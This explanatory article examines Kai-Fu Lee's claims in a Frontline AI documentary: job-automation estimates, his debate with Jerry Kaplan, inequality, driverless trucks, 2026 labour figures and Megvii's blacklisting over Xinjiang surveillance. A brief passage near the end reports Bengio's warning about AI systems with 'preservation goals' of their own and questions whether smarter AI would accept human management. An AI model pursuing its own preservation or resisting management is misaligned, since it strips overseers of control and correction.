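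The main challenge came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that two people with the same job title may do quite different tasks. So they used a survey in which workers in 21 countries reported what they did at work. Many people in "high-risk" occupations spent some of their time on things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. By this measure, only 9 per cent of American jobs were automatable. Arntz and her colleagues also warned against reading even the 9 per cent as job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks, and new technology creates some jobs.

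Osborne and Frey reasonably objected that the 9 per cent model also used workers' sex, education and income, so it rated a woman with a doctorate who drove a taxi as safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. They also doubted that cashiers' or truckers' work varies much from one employer to the next. Some of their own evidence now looks weaker. Their algorithm had classified waiters as automatable, contrary to the experts' judgement, and they thought the waiterless restaurant chain Eatsa had confirmed this, but Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

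A later OECD study, which Osborne and Frey also discuss, partly explains the gap. It estimated that 14 per cent of jobs were at high risk, meaning above 70 per cent, and that another 32 per cent had a risk of between 50 and 70 per cent and would change a great deal. The share of jobs at risk is therefore 14 per cent with a cut-off of 70 per cent, and 46 per cent with a cut-off of 50. The second figure is close to Lee's, and "somewhat or extremely threatened" fairly describes the jobs it includes.

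Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that economists' estimates ran from 9 to about 46 per cent and that he tended to "go with the higher numbers", for two reasons. The first, that both the United States and China were pushing AI forward, is a reason to expect automation sooner, but not more of it. The second, better reason was that economists imagine one robot replacing one cashier, whereas a new kind of company can make a whole job unnecessary. A loan officer may spend half the day talking to customers, which no machine does well, and still lose the job to a lending app whose customers never talk to anyone. Under Arntz and her colleagues' method, that loan officer would count as fairly safe.

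### Kaplan's objection

The film's main argument about jobs is between Lee and Jerry Kaplan. Kaplan accepts the figure that half the jobs are going away, saying "I believe that's true". But he adds that half of the jobs people did 20, 30 or 40 years ago have gone too, as has happened with each new wave of automation. He lists telephone operators, elevator operators, bowling-pin setters, secretaries and travel agents. He clearly implies that people found other work then and will again.

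Lee answers that history is a guide only when similar events have happened many times. He says most inventions are too small to compare with AI, leaving only the steam engine, electricity and the computer. He thinks AI differs from all three because it replaces "our cognitive process in doing a job in its significant entirety", and does the job much better than people do.

Even if people did find new work all three times, three cases can't settle much. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of the odds, puts the chance of another success after *n* out of *n* at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For three out of three that is 80 per cent. The remaining one-in-five chance of mass unemployment is still worrying, so Lee is right that Kaplan's history proves less than it seems to. But throwing out most of the history doesn't give Lee any evidence for the opposite view, which rests entirely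 on his claim about thinking.

Calling all three cases successes is also generous. Frey says in the film that British wages did not grow for nine decades during the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, Kaplan could be right about jobs and most people alive at the time could still be worse off.

Lee's claim about thinking didn't fit well with what he was saying elsewhere at the time. In New York that October, he was still describing AI as a narrow pattern recogniser that could not plan strategy or create anything. In *Review of AI Superpowers*, the economist Preston McAfee (not the Andrew McAfee who appears in the film) pointed out that this sounded like a tool for experts rather than a replacement for them. He thought both camps were asking the wrong question, because nearly all technology replaces some work. The effect on wages depends on whether the technology calls for more skill, as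 the bulldozer did when it replaced men with shovels, or less, as the cotton gin did. McAfee guessed that AI would be more like the bulldozer.

That was a reasonable guess about the AI of 2018, but language models have since moved well beyond a single domain. Lee was wrong about what AI couldn't do, but these wider abilities make his answer to Kaplan considerably stronger than it was when he gave it.

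Lee also argued that AI will change work faster than earlier revolutions did. He told IEEE Spectrum that those took a century or more, which gave people time to invent new jobs, while AI will take about one generation. The Computer History Museum reports that he expected unemployment to take 20 to 25 years to level off, and many of the more interesting new jobs to take 30 to 40 years to appear. Farming fits his account of earlier revolutions. Osborne and Frey note that it employed over 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 per cent now.

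Kaplan's figures don't fit it. Losing half of all jobs over 40 years means losing about 1.7 per cent of the remaining jobs each year, and losing half over 20 years means about 3.4 per cent. Lee's half in 15 years would be 4.5 per cent a year, even if every threatened job disappeared. Kaplan says he has done the research, but the film doesn't show it. If he is right, Lee is predicting losses 1.3 to 2.7 times as fast as those Americans have already lived through, which could be very painful but is a difference of degree.

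### Why white-collar work first?

In a CNBC clip in the film, a presenter suggests to Lee that AI will take white-collar jobs before blue-collar ones. "Both will happen," he says, but office jobs are easier to take because many are purely analytical and software alone can do them. He names reporters, traders, telemarketers, customer service staff and analysts. Manual work often needs hand-eye coordination, which machines don't have yet. McAfee also draws a cost argument from the book, that robots are expensive and difficult to build, while software costs almost nothing to copy once it works.

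This went against the usual view, shared by Arntz and her colleagues, that the least qualified workers would suffer most. Lee didn't always stick to his own claim. When *60 Minutes* asked which jobs would disappear, he began with chauffeurs, truck drivers, chefs and waiters.

Lee tells Frontline that his firm, Sinovation, has made about 40 investments in AI. He says most of them don't affect jobs, but "seven or eight" would lead to "a very clear displacement of human jobs". He doesn't name them in the film. In New York he mentioned companies working on lending, fast food, fruit picking and dishwashing. The dishwashing machine cost $300,000, and he said a restaurant employing five dishwashers would earn that back in a year and a half, which works out at $40,000 a year for each person replaced.

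That is unusually frank for an investor, and it gives his warning some weight. But a fifth is a share of companies, and we can't tell from it how many workers they would displace. One lending app used across a country could displace more workers than all the dishwashing machines.

### Inequality

Lee describes "the increasing gaps of haves and have-nots", with the wealthy getting wealthier and the poor poorer. He says the problem "may not be specifically related to AI", but that AI "will exacerbate that" ("it'll be worse, I think"). He thinks this will "tear the society apart". The rich will have "just too much", he says, and the poor may have almost no way to climb "out of the hole".

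Lee says that AI will worsen inequality that has other causes. Kaplan, who disagrees with him about jobs, agrees on this point. Kaplan says that automation substitutes capital for labour, and "the people with the capital win".

The film gives little of Lee's reasoning, but the book has more. He expects AI to produce monopolies and a job market with few jobs in the middle, because it rewards whoever has the most data. According to a review by AI and Faith, he also cites a Bain study in which 80 per cent of workers are affected by either displacement or wage suppression. People who keep their jobs can lose out too, because they have less bargaining power. A few years later, GZERO Media's *How robots will change the job market* carried a headline in which Lee predicts that robots will not worsen inequality. The text under it doesn't mention inequality, so it is weak evidence that he had changed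 his mind.

American figures for 2026 are consistent with his warning. International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But labour's share can fall for many reasons. In the film, Andrew McAfee shows a graph of American pay falling behind productivity long before deep learning. Lee's hedge allows for this, but it also makes his claim hard to test, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without AI.

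### Jobs and trucks by 2026

Eight of Lee's 15 years have passed, and the clearest signs of trouble are among the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total headcount has not noticeably dropped.

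Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing existing staff, so "displacement" is the wrong word for most of this change. A job that nobody offers to a graduate isn't counted as a job lost, and none of Lee's numbers cover it. The work exposed to AI is largely office work, though, so the pattern does support Lee's prediction that AI would reach office jobs first.

AI may not be the only cause. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to it. The cause is also hard to establish in individual cases. The Star's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) describes Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace people in coding jobs. Two weeks later, the company laid him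 off along with about 160 colleagues. The timing suggests AI played a part, but companies cut staff for many reasons.

The film spends much more time on truck drivers, whose jobs have proved harder to automate than its engineers expected. Alex Rodrigues, the 24-year-old head of the start-up Embark, has self-driving trucks carrying freight along Interstate 10 with a human driver in the cab. He says trucks with nobody inside will be on the road in "less than half a decade" and that he can halve his client's shipping costs. The sociologist Steve Viscelli says labour is about a third of the cost in many trucking operations. Removing the driver therefore wouldn't halve costs on its own. Most of the remaining saving would have to come from running trucks around the clock, which human drivers can't do because the law limits them to 11 hours.

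Embark went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $5 billion. In March 2023 it laid off most of its staff, and later that year the software company Applied Intuition bought it for about $71 million. Another American company, Aurora, began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Rodrigues was therefore off by only a year or two about when the technology would arrive, but he was wrong about which company would build it.

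Viscelli thought AI could significantly automate about 300,000 trucking jobs, mostly on the long stretches between motorway exits. Shawn Cumbee, the Michigan trucker in the film, wasn't worried, because he couldn't imagine a machine handling cities or backing into a loading dock. Lee expected the change to take longer than Rodrigues did. He told *60 Minutes* that driving jobs would disappear in 15 to 20 years, or in the 2030s, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

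### "A very conservative estimate"

On 2 December 2026, in a recorded interview for a *Fortune* conference in Macau, Lee said that his *60 Minutes* figure of 40 per cent "would be a very conservative estimate" because language models and agents had arrived faster than he predicted. Ganglani's report gives no new number or date, and an estimate between 40 and 50 per cent would still be below what Lee told Frontline.

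The bigger change is in which jobs Lee considers most at risk. He now says they are "pretty much left brain things", including brainstorming and strategy, though he called strategy safe in 2018. He says AI "can't take accountability", so every important task needs a human who directs the AI workers and answers for them. Presumably a company needs far fewer people for that than it now employs to do the work.

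Lee wants governments to tax the wealth AI creates and give the revenue to displaced workers. *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes this as a tax on AI labs that would also pay for retraining. In his quoted remarks, Lee mentions taxing only "AI tycoons", and in *AI Superpowers* he had called retraining important but not enough in the long run. He admits that poor countries probably won't have any tycoons, which leaves them "in a tough position".

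*AI Superpowers* had already called for heavy taxes on AI's winners, but there Lee wanted to spend some of the money on a "social investment stipend", a government salary for people who do care work, community service or education. He told IEEE Spectrum that money alone would not be enough, because many people who lost their jobs and got a government payment instead would feel that life had no meaning. He feared that some would turn to drugs or suicide.

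## How did the film present Lee, and how was it received?

The film first captions Lee as "AI scientist". It doesn't caption him as "CEO, Sinovation Ventures" until his remarks on inequality, roughly halfway through, after he has made most of his claims about China. A viewer relying on the captions would take those claims for a scientist's neutral assessment.

The narration is more open about Lee's investments. Before Lee discusses China's data, the narrator calls him an "AI scientist and businessman" and places him among the venture capitalists who finance Chinese start-ups, and Lee counts his billion-dollar companies on camera. Soon after the data claim, the narrator adds that Lee invested in Megvii. By this point, an attentive viewer knows that Lee makes money when Chinese AI companies do well, but not how much of this business he has a share in. Lee mentions his 40 or so AI investments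 only later, in the segment about work. The narrator never says whether Lee had money in Momenta or Smart Finance, the self-driving start-up and the online lender that the crew visits between Lee's remarks. The only Momenta investor the narrator names is Mercedes-Benz.

In the scene at Wired 25, the narrator says that Lee takes a "decidedly contrarian position on AI and job loss". He adds that Lee "also makes a great deal of money from AI" but, unlike most of his colleagues, is frank about the downside. This makes Lee's wealth a reason to trust him, because he seems to be speaking against his own interests. That is reasonable for his claims about jobs, although saying that AI threatens half of all jobs also tells people how powerful AI is. The narrator never points out that Lee's claims about China serve his interests, since his companies are worth more if people believe that Chinese AI is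 world-class.

"Contrarian" is also too strong a word for Lee. Just before this, Nicholas Thompson, the editor of *Wired*, says he thinks most people in Silicon Valley believe "deep down" that AI will disrupt work as nothing has before. Lee differs from them by saying so in public.

The film discloses Lee's political caution too late. Near the end, over scenes from the book tour, the narrator says that Lee "walks a careful path", avoiding criticism of the Chinese government and celebrating capitalist success. Lee has already praised that government in the first story for building roads and a city for self-driving cars, when viewers had no reason to wonder what he might be leaving out. Although viewers can look up a figure for bicycle rides, they need a warning to notice an omission, and one sentence in the first story would have been enough.

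Lee also influenced the film's narration. In the prologue, the narrator says that AI will "divide the world into two AI superpowers" without attributing the idea to Lee. Only near the end does he call it the premise of Lee's book. When Lee says that China is catching up, he therefore seems to confirm the narrator's view, although that view came largely from Lee.

### Megvii

The narrator introduces Megvii as an example of how fast China went from copying to competing. Three graduates founded it in 2011, and he calls it "a world leader in using AI to identify people". Wu Wenhao, a vice president, says the software can recognise a face on a phone in under a tenth of a second. The system also describes what one of the film's directors is wearing and guesses his age to within a few months. The narrator says this technology lets people in Beijing pay for KFC by smiling. He adds that the authorities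 in Shenzhen use facial recognition to shame and fine jaywalkers, but he doesn't say whose software they use.

Megvii returns in "The Surveillance State" as a regular exhibitor at security fairs, with cameras that track cars and identify people by their faces or the way they walk. Paul Mozur of the *New York Times* says that government spending is a big part of the boom. The film then turns to Xinjiang, and the narrator later reports that the US government has blacklisted Megvii for aiding repression there.

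The blacklisting took effect on 9 October 2019, less than four weeks before the broadcast. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, including Megvii. American suppliers would need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and officials would presume against granting one for most goods. The bureau said all 28 had been implicated in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The legal test was "reasonable cause to believe". The listing is a serious official judgement, but outsiders can't use it to check the case against Megvii because the bureau did not set out what the company in particular had done.

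The narrator quotes Megvii's objection that the decision reflected "a misunderstanding of our company and our technology". According to Elegant (2019), in *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist*, Megvii also said there were "no grounds" for the listing, because projects in Xinjiang had brought in around 1 per cent of its revenue in 2018 and nothing in the first half of 2019. By that account, Xinjiang was a small market for Megvii, but the company also conceded that it had worked there, and its share of revenue from the region doesn't show what its systems did.

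The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records another defence: Megvii required clients not to weaponise its technology or use it for illegal purposes. That is little protection where the client is the police and the state decides what is legal. The film leaves out a better point in the company's favour. AI Business' *The US hits major Chinese AI companies with export controls* reports that Human Rights Watch had linked Megvii to mass surveillance earlier in 2019, then issued a correction stating that Megvii's software was never actively used. The correction removes one accusation, but it doesn't explain the Xinjiang revenue or show what evidence the US government had.

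In the film's last minutes, the narrator says that Lee invested early in Megvii and that he "says he's reduced his stake and doesn't speak for the company". The narrator gives no figure or date, so viewers can't tell how much Lee sold, or whether he sold before the blacklisting or because of it.

Lee still had ties to Megvii ten months after the broadcast, when Mo (2020), in *Kai-Fu Lee's Remarks Set Off Firestorm Over Facial Recognition*, described his firm, Sinovation, as an investor in the company. Lee had just told a forum in Beijing that Sinovation helped Megvii find early partners, including the payments company Ant Group and the selfie app Meitu, and that Megvii collected facial data from them. Ant and Meitu denied it, and Megvii said it wouldn't ask partners for user data. Lee apologised and said that the partnerships had involved no sharing of users' data. Mo's report gives no evidence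 that his original claim about the data was true. But a Sinovation partner confirmed that the firm had introduced Megvii to companies that could use its technology, so its role went beyond investing.

Megvii continued to face opposition over Xinjiang. After it applied in 2019 to list its shares in Hong Kong, investors and activists petitioned the exchange to refuse, Fortune (2021) reports. Megvii sent the exchange a 600-page account of its "minimal" ties to Xinjiang, but in March 2021 it applied to list in Shanghai instead. That December the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company, a decision that Megvii again called groundless, according to Xu (2021) in *US Decision to Blacklist Megvii Is 'Groundless,' Won't Affect Operations*.

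### Lee's answer on surveillance

Right after mentioning the stake, the narrator says Lee "chose his words carefully" when asked about the government's use of AI for social control. Lee replies that AI can serve good or evil, and asks how governments can keep citizens safe without encroaching on their rights and privacy. He thinks every country "will be tempted to use AI probably beyond the limits" that he and the interviewer would like.

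Others in the film have already described China's surveillance. Xiao Qiang, a researcher at Berkeley, says the country is "on its way to building a total surveillance state" and describes a project called Sharp Eyes, which is putting cameras on every major street and in every village. But he adds that no final version of the "social credit" system exists yet. Sophie Richardson, the China director of Human Rights Watch, says that the authorities are detaining up to a million Turkic Muslims without any legal basis. She says officials record what language people speak at home and how often they pray, and use this to decide whom to send to the camps. Nury Turkel, a Uighur lawyer and activist, says that outside the camps, police photograph Uighurs on their way to work and scan their phones. He calls this "collective punishment of an ethnic group" and says that China is promoting the same methods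 to Pakistan, Venezuela and Sudan.

Lee sounds evasive beside Richardson and Turkel, who talk about what one government is already doing. He talks about what governments will be tempted to do, and names neither China nor Xinjiang. The filmmakers did not include the question, though, so it is unclear whether the interviewer named Xinjiang either.

Lee's answer has some merit. The film's previous story is about surveillance by American companies, so it is reasonable to say that every country has a problem. "Beyond the limits" is a mild criticism that includes China. Lee also runs a firm in Beijing, and the China scholar Orville Schell says in the film that Chinese companies exist "at the sufferance of the party". The same presumably applies to the people who finance them, so Lee's silence on Xinjiang is poor evidence of what he thinks about it. But because of that silence, viewers should not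 rely on him for this part of the story, and Fanning and Docherty imply this by putting the stake in Megvii right before his answer.

### Bengio's last word

Lee and Yoshua Bengio agree on more than the film's editing suggests. Both treat AI as a tool that people can use well or badly. Bengio says that AIs "will serve the people who control those tools", and that democracy is in danger if those people's interests conflict with it. They differ on who should act. Lee asks how governments can limit themselves, while Bengio gives scientists some of the responsibility and compares AI researchers to the physicists who warned governments about nuclear war.

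The order of the final scenes favours Bengio. Lee says that if people do a very good job over the next 20 years, their children will look back on AI as "an age of enlightenment". The narrator asks what happens if they mishandle it, and brings up Megvii. After Lee answers, Bengio says that current uses of AI are not necessarily making society better and that AI threatens democracy unless social norms improve. He adds that people can't "just race ahead without thinking about the potential outcomes".

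After nearly two hours about a race between two countries, Bengio's warning that AI may damage democracy sounds like a verdict. He is more convincing than Lee would be, since nothing in the film ties him to a company that gains from the race. But the warning is an odd ending for the Xinjiang story, because it offers little to people who have never lived in a democracy, and nobody returns to what Turkel said.

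In the film, neither man discusses whether people could lose control of AI itself. Lee comes closest at Wired 25, where he calls it a myth that AI being so good at a single task means "one day we'll wake up and we'll all be enslaved".

Bengio now worries about this. In *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports his warning that companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by building machines with "preservation goals" of their own. But Bengio also told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because research at LawZero, his non-profit, points to a technical solution.

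Lee talks more about responsibility than about control. In Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he advises people to become accountable, so that others can trust them to manage AI. His advice assumes that AI smarter than its managers will let them manage it.

### The press release

Frontline's press release of 31 October 2019 makes Lee sound surer about AI's role in inequality than he does in the film. The publicists left out his remark that the problem "may not be specifically related to AI" and changed the wording of his warning. In the film, he says "that" will tear society apart, which most naturally means the widening gap. In the release, he says "I think it will tear the society apart", where "it" seems to mean AI. The publicists themselves write that AI will "contribute to" inequality, so a careful reader gets roughly the right idea, but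 anyone who copies only the quotation will not.

They also reworded Lee's comparison with Saudi Arabia, so that he calls China "the Saudi Arabia of data" instead of "the new Saudi Arabia". The meaning is the same, so the change matters only to people who want to quote him.

The release's omissions matter more. It opens with "The New Space Race" and a contest to "seize control" of AI, but leaves out Lee's wish for the United States and China to work together. It has a paragraph on Xinjiang but doesn't mention Megvii, Lee's stake in it or his answer on surveillance. It does identify Lee more plainly than the film does, calling him a "venture capitalist" at first mention.

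### Awards, teaching and reviews

In 2020 the National Academy of Television Arts and Sciences nominated the film for a News and Documentary Emmy in the business and economic documentary category. Frontline received 15 nominations that year, according to Blatt (2020), in *FRONTLINE Nominated for 15 Emmy Awards*. The Emmys list five nominees in the category, and the winner was "The Myth of the Medallion", an episode of the *New York Times* series *The Weekly*.

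Teachers and universities have recommended the film. AI4K12, an initiative to teach AI in American schools, lists it for "high school and up" and puts Lee first among the interviewees. The State Department's discussion guide is for public screenings abroad. Boise State University's *Documentary* is a short page with a link to the film and Frontline's own summary. UCD4IDS's *PBS FRONTLINE*, from a data-science institute at the University of California, Davis, just recommends the film to colleagues as viewing for a long weekend. These sources show that educators thought the film worth watching, but not how many classes have watched it or what students thought of Lee.

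There seem to be few published reviews. Dan Clendenin gave the film a paragraph on the Christian website Journey with Jesus, calling it an "excellent if terrifying introduction" to AI for non-technical people. He found the two stories about surveillance the most troubling. He also wrote that driverless trucks were "already here", although the film shows a driver in the cab. Clendenin doesn't name Lee, but he repeats Lee's side of the argument with Kaplan as fact, writing that AI's disruption of work is "qualitatively different" from anything in the past and on a par with the steam engine, electricity and the computer.
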